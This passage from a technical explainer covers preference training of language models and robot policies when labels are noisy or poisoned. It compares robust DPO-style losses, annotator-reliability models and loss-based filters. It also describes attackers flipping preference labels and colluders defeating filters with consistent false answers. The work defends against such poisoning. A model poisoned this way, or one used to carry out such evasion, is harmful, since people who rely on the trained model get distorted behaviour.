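| Similarity, 20% flipped at random | The learned measure of difference becomes less useful | Tested on a simulated robot arm, not on a pretrained vision model |
| Similarity, all random | With a penalty towards the start, neighbours mostly stay the same | Inferred from the form of the penalty |
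| Similarity, all wrong | Either no change or substantial harm | Tested with the gLocal transform |

### Do larger models resist false answers or learn them faster?

A larger pretrained model may limit the damage or worsen it, depending on the kind of falsehood. Suppose 50 comparisons concern sourdough, which a small model represents with a feature of size 0.3 and a larger model with a feature of size 1. The squared singular values are then 4.5 and 50. With b = 10, the small model learns 31% of whatever pattern the labels contain, and the larger one learns 83%. The larger model therefore learns more from honest labels, but it also learns more of the error if one person has reversed all 50.

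Random errors should affect a larger model less if its features are better organized. Xue and colleagues report that contrastive features from larger networks were more robust to random label errors. Of the three networks Wang and Zhang tested, EfficientNet-B0 has the most features per image. It lost the most accuracy under the default penalty but was the most accurate under a tuned one. More features can therefore help or hurt, depending on how well the developers regularize the layer on top.

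There is less evidence about preference labels flipped deliberately by an attacker. In the attacks that made answers longer, the larger Llama model wasn't consistently safer than the smaller one. The two models differed in their features as well as their size, and a single pair can't establish a trend. Developers have no good reason to rely on model size to protect against poisoning.

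## Can a preference loss be made to tolerate wrong answers?

Developers who can't remove the false answers from a dataset can change the training loss so that those answers do less harm. In theory, several modified losses recover the right ranking from randomly flipped answers, given enough data. In tests on language models, they have often beaten plain DPO by only a few percentage points. The largest gains came in tests where the flips followed a pattern that the method was built to learn. Flips chosen by an attacker need a different defence that limits how far any single comparison can move the model.

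In the formulas below, z is the score gap, the score of the answer recorded as better minus the score of the other. In DPO, z is β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. The ordinary loss is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and reversing the recorded preference changes it to ℓ(−z).

### Label smoothing puts a ceiling on the gap

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the losses for both possible answers. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write it as

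loss = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z)

This is a form of label smoothing. With ε = 0.2, each record counts as 80% of a vote for the recorded winner and 20% for the loser.

The slope of ℓ(z) is σ(z) − 1 and the slope of ℓ(−z) is σ(z), so the slope of the mixture is σ(z) − (1 − ε). It reaches zero when σ(z) = 1 − ε, which means

z = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The gap between the two scores stops growing at 1.39 when ε = 0.2, and at 2.20 when ε = 0.1. Beyond that limit, training on the comparison narrows the gap. Plain DPO has no such limit, so a model that memorizes a flipped record can keep widening the gap in the wrong direction. The limit is still loose for a policy. With β = 0.1, a gap of 1.39 allows the policy's odds of writing one answer rather than the other to reach about a million times the reference's odds.

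Conservative DPO limits the effect of a flip but doesn't correct for it. Random flips at a rate of 20% already make a unanimous preference appear as 0.80. Smoothing at the same rate then moves the target to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the learned gap is 0.75 instead of the 1.39 learned with the ordinary loss. The better answer still scores higher, but the model underestimates the gap even more than it already would with the ordinary loss. Lee and colleagues, who weren't proposing a robust loss of their own, found that label smoothing didn't help their simulated robots.

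### Robust DPO subtracts the effect of flips

Chowdhury and colleagues change the plus sign to a minus sign and rescale the result:

loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, the loss for the recorded answer has weight 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and the loss for the opposite answer has weight −0.2/0.6 = −0.33.

These weights make the average loss on flipped data equal the loss on correct data. Let z now be the gap in favour of the correct answer. With probability 1 − ε the record is correct, and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε the record is flipped, and z and −z change places. In the average of the two cases, the total weight on ℓ(z) is

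[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1

and the total weight on ℓ(−z) is

[−(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε)] / (1 − 2ε) = 0

Averaged over correct and flipped records, the robust loss equals ℓ(z), the ordinary loss on a correct record. For example, when the correct answer leads by 1, the ordinary loss on a correct record is 0.31. If 20% of records are flipped (ε = 0.2), the robust loss is −0.02 for a correct record and 1.65 for a flipped one, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 ≈ 0.31.

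At the same lead of 1, the ordinary loss widens the lead with a force of 0.27 when the data is correct. With 20% of the records flipped, the average force falls to 0.07, because the flipped records push hard in the other direction. Robust DPO restores the average to 0.27. Conservative DPO lowers it to −0.05, which narrows the lead.

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that robust DPO gives every record more weight in the gradient than plain DPO does, including the flipped records. It doesn't identify which records are flipped, and relies on the correct ones to outweigh them. The added weight is ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 at ε = 0.2, and it stays constant as the gap grows. If a model is flexible enough to fit each comparison separately, the loss on a flipped record can fall without limit as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

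The correction also makes the loss less stable. Its standard deviation across possible flips is

|z| · √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε)

which is 0.67 times the gap at ε = 0.2 and 2.45 times the gap at ε = 0.4. More data can average this out. For policies with fixed features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons give the same guarantee as correct data, which matches the upper bound for random flips in general.

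In their main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped at random. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews on a scale with a maximum near 1. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO scored 0.99, as high as plain DPO on unflipped data. On the flipped data, plain DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO scored 0.83. When the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used PPO, the scores were 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss.

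### What a wrong guess of the flip rate does

Robust DPO needs to know ε. Suppose a developer assumes a rate q, and a share p′ of the records favours one answer. The loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of

(p′ − q) / (1 − 2q)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to a true preference of 90% with 20% of the records flipped, which appears in the data as 74%.

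| Loss | Preference the model learns | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 90% | 2.20 |
| Plain DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| Conservative DPO, assuming 20% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO, assuming 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| Robust DPO, assuming 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO, assuming 30% | Formula gives 110% | Grows without limit |

A guess that is too low removes only part of the shrinkage, which is still better than no correction. A guess that is too high is riskier, because every preference that appears in the data at a rate above 1 − q gets an unlimited gap. If the model can fit them all, its strongest preferences become indistinguishable from one another.

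Even the correct average rate can be wrong for individual pairs. Suppose half of the pairs never flip and the other half flip 40% of the time. Setting ε to the 20% average overcorrects the first half and undercorrects the second. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on held-out comparisons. Uniform random flips in the held-out set don't change which value has the highest expected accuracy. But accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it is a poor test of whether the gaps between them are right.

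### Losses that don't need the flip rate

Some losses tolerate random flips without knowing how common they are. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant C. With a flip rate of ε, its average is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε[C − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εC

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals a constant C, flipped answers scale the loss down and add a constant, so the same scores still minimize it. The ordinary preference loss isn't symmetric, because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) grows with the gap between the scores. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is symmetric with C = 1. The simplest form of the capped triplet loss t-ETE is too, because the losses before and after swapping the two distances add up to 1.

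The sigmoid loss is also bounded. When a record contradicts the model by a gap of 4, the gradient with respect to that gap has a size of 0.98 under plain DPO and 0.02 under the sigmoid loss. Blatantly flipped records therefore have almost no effect on training, but neither do correct records that contradict a confident mistake by the model.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that minimizing a symmetric loss preserves the true order of the answers, and that a policy trained on correctly ordered scores beats the reference policy on average. The proof assumes unlimited data covering every pair of answers. A symmetric loss doesn't recover how strong a preference is. If the model is flexible enough, minimizing the loss widens the gap between the two answers' scores without limit, whether the preference is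 55–45 or 99–1.

The flip rate may also depend on an answer's position. If the project shuffles the answers, and annotators flip 5% of correct "left" labels and 30% of correct "right" ones, the average loss is the same as with a uniform flip rate of 17.5%. Nishimori and colleagues give another example of uneven flips, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's. Their guarantee doesn't cover that annotator, because it requires both flip rates to be below one half.

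They first trained small networks to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger, making 100 passes over 10,000 comparisons. With 30% of the labels flipped, the ordinary loss reached 66.2% accuracy and the sigmoid loss reached 80.9%. The unhinged loss, 1 − z, which is symmetric but unbounded, reached only 70.0% with the flipped labels and 77.7% without them, so symmetry alone doesn't explain the improvement.

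The differences were much smaller when Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 comparisons in a single pass. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. The figures are win rates, averaged over ten sets of generated answers. ROPO is an earlier method, and they tested only its loss, which mixes the ordinary and sigmoid losses.

| Loss | Anthropic HH, none added | Anthropic HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, none added | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
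|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO, given the true rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Conservative and robust DPO made almost no difference here, possibly because short training leaves most gaps near zero. At a gap of zero and ε = 0.4, the force is 0.1 for conservative DPO, 0.5 for plain DPO and 2.5 for robust DPO, but each loss applies the same force to every comparison. The losses then differ mainly in step size, and common training algorithms largely cancel that difference.

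When Nishimori and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, the sigmoid loss beat plain DPO by 2.5 points on the Anthropic data and 5.2 points on UltraFeedback. It already led by 1.3 and 3.0 points without added flips, which may be because the original labels contain errors or because the sigmoid loss suits this task for other reasons. Only the increase in its lead, 1.2 and 2.2 points, clearly comes from the added flips.

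Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, reach a similar loss from another direction. Their distributionally robust DPO, or Dr. DPO, minimizes

−β′ log(average of σ(z)^(1/β′))

where β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. In effect, each record's weight in training is multiplied by σ(z)^(1/β′), so records that the model finds implausible count for less. With β′ = 1, a record to which the model gives a 90% probability gets nine times the multiplier of one to which it gives 10%. The ratio is 81 with β′ = 0.5 and 3 with β′ = 2. As β′ grows, the method approaches plain DPO.

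Dr. DPO gives more weight to records that the model already fits well. Distributionally robust optimization usually prepares a model for the least favourable version of its data, which would give more weight to badly fitted records instead. At β′ = 1, minimizing Dr. DPO's loss over the whole dataset is the same as maximizing the average of σ(z), which the sigmoid loss also does, so the two methods are less independent than their derivations suggest.

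Wu and colleagues motivated the method with a test on film reviews, in which plain DPO performed much worse after they swapped 40% of the pairs. Lowering β didn't restore its performance. They report that Dr. DPO improved on plain DPO both with and without noise. The developer doesn't have to estimate a flip rate but must choose β′.

### A correction term for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most comparisons are sound and a few may be badly wrong. Their method, R³M, gives every comparison its own correction δ and charges a price λ for using it:

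loss = −log σ(z + δ) + λ|δ|

The best correction has a simple formula:

δ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − z)

R³M limits each record's push on the scores to a maximum force of λ. If λ = 0.6 and a record contradicts the model by a gap of 4, its correction is 3.59 and its force is 0.6 instead of 0.98. The penalized adjustments in robust ordinal embedding work in much the same way. A lower λ gives more protection against wrong answers, but it also affects ordinary comparisons. At λ = 0.1, the model learns no more from a comparison it gets wrong than from one it already gets right by a gap of less than 2.20, because both have a force of 0.1.

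Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned scores is at most on the order of (s + m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted comparisons, m the number of scores to learn and n the total number of comparisons. The corruption can take any form, but the bound approaches zero only if s grows more slowly than n, so collecting more data isn't enough if 10% of the comparisons are always corrupt.

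The proof is also limited because it uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above, which makes the best correction always zero. R³M is then just the ordinary loss with a limit on the size of the scores. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the corrections improve on the ordinary loss, and any evidence that they do has to come from experiments.

In those experiments, simulated robots learned how to move using comparisons with three kinds of error. Scores are fractions of what a robot achieved with the true reward, averaged over ten runs. At the highest level of difficulty-dependent error, R³M raised the score from 0.79 to 0.89 for a running robot called HalfCheetah and from 0.53 to 0.66 for a four-legged robot called Ant. R³M also usually helped when the simulated annotator gave too much weight to the end of each clip.

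The hardest test flipped the preferences for the pairs with the largest true difference in quality. When a quarter of each batch was flipped, R³M performed better than the ordinary loss on both HalfCheetah (0.21 against 0.09) and Ant (0.26 against 0.21), but neither loss produced a useful robot. When 6% was flipped, R³M did slightly worse than the ordinary loss on HalfCheetah (0.90 against 0.94).

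Bukharin and colleagues also combined R³M with DPO on Llama-2-7B, using human preferences without added flips. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the answers with those of the model before preference training. Adding R³M to DPO raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. A simpler approach, which trained once, discarded doubtful pairs and trained again, reached 62.6% on summaries but required twice as much training. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, R³M still outperformed plain DPO.

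### A flip rate for each pair of answers

A loss that assumes one flip rate can't correct a pair that annotators usually get wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip*, from December 2025, proposes a loss called FA-DPO in which the rate depends on the pair. If p = σ(z) is the model's probability for the recorded answer and ε_x is the flip probability for pair x, the loss is

−log[(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)]

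The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing this record, either because it is correct or because the opposite answer was flipped. With ε_x = 0.2, the loss can't exceed 1.61, and a record that contradicts the model by a gap of 4 has a force of only 0.05. At ε_x = 0.5 the force is zero. Above 0.5 it reverses, so training treats the record as evidence for the opposite answer. None of the losses with a uniform flip rate below one half can reverse the force on a record.

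A small logistic model estimates ε_x from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the language model and their current scores under the policy. Training first warms up this flip model, then alternates between updating it and updating the policy.

The theory shows that the policy will be right if the flip probabilities are right, and that the flip probabilities will converge if the policy's preferences are right. It doesn't guarantee that training will correct both when both start out wrong. The data alone can't distinguish frequent flips from an opposite preference. If some users sincerely want longer answers, a flip model based on length could mistake their preference for an error and reverse it.

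The experiments simulated label flips that depended on features of the answers. The table gives results with 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy is the share of correctly labelled test pairs that the policy ranks correctly, and the win rate is against the model before preference training.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, plain DPO | Accuracy, robust DPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, plain DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
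|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.1% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |

These gains are far larger than those of the other losses, but the test strongly favoured FA-DPO. The researchers chose which pairs to flip using a logistic model of the same type that FA-DPO fits, and flipped every pair whose predicted probability exceeded 80%. The flips therefore followed a consistent rule, and a method that learns the rule can reverse them. Human errors may not follow a consistent rule, or may follow one that depends on features the flip model lacks.

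The warm-up also raised accuracy on HH_Golden with 20% flips, from 77–85% to 97–99%. On the original UltraFeedback labels, FA-DPO raised Pythia's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate of 66.9% was almost the same as plain DPO's 67.0%.

Robust DPO's results vary widely between papers. It matched training on correct data in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, made no difference in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment, and slightly lowered accuracy in three of the four tests above. The last of these used flips that violate its assumption. Each team was also either presenting robust DPO as its own method or comparing it with a method of its own, so the differences may partly reflect how each team tuned and tested the methods.

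### Limiting flips that an attacker chooses

An attacker can choose flips that look plausible, so reducing the weight of implausible records isn't enough. Yang and colleagues instead reduce the weight of comparisons that would do the most damage if flipped. They score each comparison's impact by the size of the gradient shift that a flip would cause. For a policy with fixed features, a developer can calculate this score before training.

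Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the developer wants to withstand. It doesn't identify false answers. Flipping a label doesn't change a comparison's score, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't influence which comparisons are removed. An attacker who also writes the responses being compared could, but the method isn't designed for that case.

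Soft-Trim-K keeps these comparisons but gives the one at rank r a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

where τ controls how gradual the reduction is. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The comparison with the highest score then has a weight of 0.09, the one at rank 24,000 has 0.30, and the weights approach 1 near the cutoff. Together, the 48,000 comparisons keep about 38% of their original weight.

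The guarantee limits how far the gradient can be from the gradient on the full, correctly labelled data. For Trim-K, the error has two parts:

- Clean bias is the error from discarding correct comparisons. It is at most (K·s₊ + S)/N, where N is the number of comparisons, S is the sum of the K highest scores and s₊ is the next highest score.
- Surviving attack effect is the error from flips among the comparisons that remain. It is at most K·s₊/(N − K).

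For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.5, and K = 100. The clean bias is at most 0.25 and the surviving attack effect is at most 0.06, so the total is at most 0.31. Without any defence, 100 flips could shift the gradient by at most S/N = 0.20. The calculable guarantee is never better than this undefended limit, because its clean-bias part already includes S/N. Trimming improves the worst case only if the actual clean bias is much smaller than its bound, which happens when the discarded comparisons would train the model in roughly the same way as those that remain.

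Yang and colleagues tested the methods on their 160,000 SHP comparisons. When the attacker flipped the labels on the 30% with the highest impact scores, the KL divergence from the policy trained on the original labels was 0.155 for plain DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K.

This attack was the best case for Trim-K, which removed exactly the comparisons that the attacker had flipped and left 112,000 with their original labels. The same 112,000 would remain if nobody had attacked, so the 0.018 is also a good estimate of how much Trim-K reduces performance on clean data at this setting.

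The attack that aims at a chosen target policy was harder to stop, because its flips weren't concentrated among the highest-scoring comparisons. Against this attack, Yang and colleagues combined trimming with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy's weights. With the penalty alone, the divergence was 0.130. Adding Soft-Trim-K lowered it to 0.123 (about 5%), and adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.118 (about 9%). However, the penalty also holds back legitimate learning.

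The developer has to choose K without knowing how many labels an attacker flipped. The guarantee no longer applies if K is too low, and training loses more useful comparisons than necessary if it is too high. Across three datasets, trimming combined with the penalty beat plain DPO when an attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues proved their guarantees only for policies with fixed features, and ran only preliminary tests on small policies whose features were not fixed.

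| Method | Assumption about false answers | What the developer must supply | Noise in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | Every answer is equally likely to flip | A flip rate | Random flips, 20–40%; simulated item-dependent flips, 10–40% |
| Robust DPO | Every answer is equally likely to flip | An accurate flip rate below 50% | Random flips, 20–40%; simulated item-dependent flips, 10–40% |
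| Sigmoid loss | Flips are random and rarer than 50% | No flip rate | Random flips, 10–40% |
| Dr. DPO | Records that the model finds implausible are less reliable | The setting β′ | Randomly swapped pairs |
| R³M | Few comparisons are corrupt, in any way | The penalty λ | Difficulty-dependent and short-sighted errors; flips of the clearest pairs, 6–25%; random flips |
| FA-DPO | Flips depend on measurable features of the answers | The relevant features and a model good enough to start from | Simulated item-dependent flips, 10–40% |
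| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | An attacker flips at most K labels, and the features are fixed | An upper limit K, and τ for the soft version | Chosen flips, mainly 30% |

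## Can false answers and unreliable annotators be found?

Researchers who can identify false answers can delete or correct them, so they don't need a loss function designed to tolerate them. Unreliable annotators are easier to find than individual false answers because each annotator gives many answers that can be checked. The methods for finding either one compare answers with other answers or with the predictions of a model trained on them. These methods work well when errors are isolated, but badly when many answers contain the same error.

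### Test questions and repeated answers

The simplest check, used in collecting the NIGHTS dataset, is to mix in questions with an obvious answer. If a project uses 20 such questions and allows two mistakes, an annotator who gets 5% of them wrong on average passes 92% of the time, one who gets 20% wrong passes 21% of the time, and one who clicks at random almost never passes. But Dev, who misreports only when answer 5 appears, would pass every time, as would most AI agents like the one Westwood built.

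Asking Dev the same question twice doesn't expose him either, because he repeats his false answer. When several people answer the same question, the project can also compare their answers.

### Reliability from agreement alone

Agreement between annotators can reveal how accurate each of them is, even if nobody knows the correct answers. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this to combine labels from crowd workers and simple programs.

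Let Ada, Ben and Cleo be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent errors. Record each vote v as +1 or −1, and the unknown correct answer Y the same way. The product vY is +1 when the annotator is right and −1 when she is wrong, so its average is

a = 2 × accuracy − 1

This gives 0.8 for Ada, 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Cleo. Nobody can observe these values directly. However, because Y² is always 1, the product of two people's votes, v₁v₂, equals (v₁Y)(v₂Y). If their errors are independent, the average of this product is a₁a₂, and the project can calculate that average from how often the two agree.

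| Annotators | How often they agree | Average product of their votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ada and Cleo | 66% | 0.32 |
| Ben and Cleo | 62% | 0.24 |

Three products are enough to solve for three unknowns. For Ada,

|a| = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

and the same calculation gives 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Cleo. In practice the products are estimates. With only the 45 bread comparisons, each has a typical error of about 0.14, so Ben and Cleo's product could easily come out at 0.10 or 0.38.

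The calculation gives the size of each a but not its sign. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same table, so the project has to assume that most annotators are right more often than wrong. If Ben and Cleo secretly arrange to reverse all their answers, they still agree with each other 62% of the time, and both usually disagree with Ada. If the project then assumes that most annotators are usually right, the formula gives Ada an accuracy of 10%.

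Colluders can also defeat the method by copying. If Ben and Cleo both submit the answers of one language model that is right 70% of the time, their votes always match. The formula then estimates their accuracy at 100% and lowers its estimate of Ada's from 90% to 66%. *Fast and Three-rious* lets the user declare which sources depend on each other, but colluders have no reason to reveal their copying.

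Hard questions cause a milder version of the same problem. If everyone is right on half of the questions and guesses on the other half, true accuracy is 75%, but the formula gives 85%, because the errors all fall on the same questions.

### Dawid–Skene and Crowd-BT

The classic method for finding false answers and unreliable annotators is the Dawid–Skene model, which Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating the annotators' error rates. It starts with the majority answer to each question and counts how often each annotator disagrees with it. It then recalculates how probable each answer is, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Each annotator has a separate error rate for each correct answer, so the model can recognize someone who always clicks left.

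When errors are equally likely in both directions, a vote's weight is the logarithm of the annotator's odds of being right. This is 2.20 for Ada, 1.39 for Ben and 0.85 for Cleo. If all three agree, their answer has a 98.8% chance of being correct. If Ben and Cleo outvote Ada, their answer has only a 50.9% chance. A simple majority vote would record both labels as equally certain.

Dawid–Skene needs several votes on the same question, which many preference datasets lack. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method, combines it with the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer i has a score s_i and each annotator k has a reliability η_k:

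P(k prefers i to j) = η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i)

An annotator with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities, one with η = 0.5 answers at random, and one with η = 0 reverses the probabilities. Because Crowd-BT uses the same item scores for all annotators, it can compare two annotators who never judged the same pair.

It also takes difficulty into account. A wrong answer is evidence that an annotator is guessing (η = 0.5) rather than fairly reliable (η = 0.9), and this evidence counts about 15 times as much on a pair with a gap of 3 as on a pair with a gap of 0.2.

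Crowd-BT still gives each annotator only one number, η. Dev reverses four of his 45 judgements and Ada reverses about 10% of hers, so the two would probably get similar values. To catch Dev, the project has to check which answers his errors favour. If four of the 45 pairs were flipped at random, all four would involve the same answer less than 1% of the time.

### Filtering by training loss

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so a comparison that still has a high loss early in training is more likely to be false. *RIME* uses this to filter out likely false comparisons when training robots from preferences.

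If every correct comparison has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A flipped comparison then has a loss of at least

−log(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2

With ρ = 0.1, every flipped comparison has a loss of at least 2.35, so flipped and correct comparisons are easy to separate. At ρ = 0.69, the model gives the right answer a probability of 50% on its least certain correct comparison, and the losses of the two groups start to overlap.

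RIME sets its loss threshold from this formula and adds an uncertainty margin that shrinks during training. It trains on comparisons with a loss below the threshold, reverses labels with a loss above 6.9 (those the model gives a probability of less than one in a thousand), and leaves out the rest. The reward model would choose badly at the start, so RIME first trains it to predict how novel a situation is, which requires no human answers.

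The table shows results with 30% of a simulated teacher's answers flipped at random. The first column is a score for walking, and the others are success rates. PEBBLE is the algorithm RIME is built on. ADT is a simpler filter that drops the comparisons with the highest loss, up to 30% of the total.

| Method | Walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 ± 157 | 22.0% ± 13.8 | 8.6% ± 4.8 |
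| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 ± 172 | 27.8% ± 21.0 | 4.2% ± 2.3 |
| PEBBLE with ADT | 572 ± 247 | 74.1% ± 20.9 | 37.6% ± 26.1 |
| RIME | 741 ± 139 | 80.0% ± 27.7 | 58.5% ± 42.0 |

Both filters helped a lot, but RIME's lead over ADT is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. Filtering also didn't make up for having fewer answers. With half as many, RIME's success rate at pressing the button fell from 80.0% to 38.8%.

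In a small trial, five students with no knowledge of robotics gave 100 answers to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Some of these contradictions may have been differences of opinion about what a good backflip looks like.

### Filtering by a vote of reward models

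*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models. Ten reward models score both answers in each comparison, and the researchers calculate the mean and spread of the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. A mean below zero suggests a false label, a mean near zero suggests an ambiguous pair, and a high mean suggests a strong preference.

The ten reward models were trained on these same labels, yet their scores still contradicted some of them. In one case the recorded winner scored 5.86 points lower than the loser on average, with a spread of only 0.75. Labels with a higher mean gap also matched GPT-4's judgement more often. This supports using the mean gap to find false labels, but GPT-4 and the reward models may prefer the same fluent wrong answers, so it doesn't establish how many of the suspect labels were false.

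### Why correct answers are removed too

A correct answer to a hard question can have as high a loss as a false answer to an easy one. In an invented dataset of 1,000 comparisons, 20% of the labels are flipped at random. Half of the pairs are clear, and the model ranks them all correctly, but it is right on only 60% of the other half, which are close. A filter that discards every comparison whose label contradicts the model would remove about 160 false labels and 160 correct ones, and all of those correct labels would come from the close pairs.

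| | Clear pairs | Close pairs, model right | Close pairs, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels kept | 400 | 240 | 0 |
| Correct labels discarded | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Flips discarded | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Flips kept | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The filter catches 80% of the flips and lowers the flip rate from 20% to 6%. But half of the labels it discards are correct, and they are the ones the model could have learned from. On the 200 pairs that the model gets wrong, only false labels remain. A filter that removes only strong contradictions would keep most of these correct labels, but it would miss most flips on close pairs.

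### Noise filters in metric learning

Deep metric learning trains a similarity model from class labels instead of comparisons. The network learns to place photographs of the same bird species, for example, close together. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Noise-Resistant Deep Metric Learning with Probabilistic Instance Filtering*, present a filter called PRISM, which compares each photograph with stored photographs that have already passed the filter. In its simplest version, the probability that label y is correct is

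exp(T_y) / Σ exp(T_k)

where T_k is the photograph's average similarity to the stored photographs of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. PRISM trains only on photographs above a threshold. A refined version also considers how tightly each class clusters.

When half of the labels in a bird collection were replaced at random, after 2,500 training steps nearly 100% of the photographs that the refined version kept had correct labels. This figure doesn't count correctly labelled photographs that the filter discarded. However, most correct labels had a probability near 1 and most false ones near 0, so few were hard to tell apart. In the simplest version, the two groups overlapped considerably.

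The benefit to the trained model depended on the kind of error. The figures are the share of test photographs whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, with one loss function and the refined filter.

| Training labels | No filter | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 50% false at random | 51.2% | 61.1% |
| Birds, 50% false in clusters of similar images | 56.4% | 59.1% |
| Cars, naturally occurring errors | 70.8% | 72.2% |
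| Food, naturally occurring errors | 69.6% | 69.9% |

The small gains on natural errors may partly reflect a lower error rate. PRISM also has an advantage over a filter for triplets because it can check a bird's label against many other photographs of the same species, and a single triplet answer has no such group. The closest equivalent is the adjustment term in robust ordinal embedding, which checks an answer against the positions that all the other answers imply.

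### Filters against poisoning

RIME's simulated teachers made random mistakes, declared ties or judged short-sightedly, and PRISM's false labels were random, clustered or naturally occurring. None of these errors came from an attacker trying to get past the filter.

The obvious strategy for such an attacker is to make the false answers consistent. If the attacker flips 60 of 100 comparisons about sourdough in the same direction, a model trained on them will learn the false preference, and the 40 honest answers will have the higher loss. A loss-based filter would then delete the honest answers, leaving only the false ones. If only the attacker mentions a subject, such as the imaginary wag, no honest answers contradict the false ones. PRISM's smaller gain on clustered errors fits this reasoning, though nobody chose those errors to cause harm.

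Yang and colleagues tested a defence against chosen flips, but it trims comparisons according to their possible impact and isn't designed to detect false ones.

### Why annotators exaggerate

Annotators who care about the finished model can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people and two possible outputs. In a version adapted to the bread project, Dev cares only about sourdough and Cleo only about brevity. Output A has a value of 0.5 on both features, and output B has 0.75 on sourdough and 0 on brevity.

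If Cleo and Dev both answer honestly, the developer gives the two features equal weight, and A wins by 1 to 0.75. Dev gets 0.5. If Dev is honest about liking sourdough but pretends to dislike brevity as much as Cleo likes it, their opinions on brevity cancel, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Dev now gets 0.75 and Cleo gets nothing.

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by answering falsely, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total benefit. The proof relies on a theorem that, with three or more possible outcomes, a strategyproof voting rule must always follow one fixed voter. If a method has four annotators, for example, the one it follows may slightly prefer an output that is worthless to the other three, so the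 total benefit is 1 when it could have been nearly 4.

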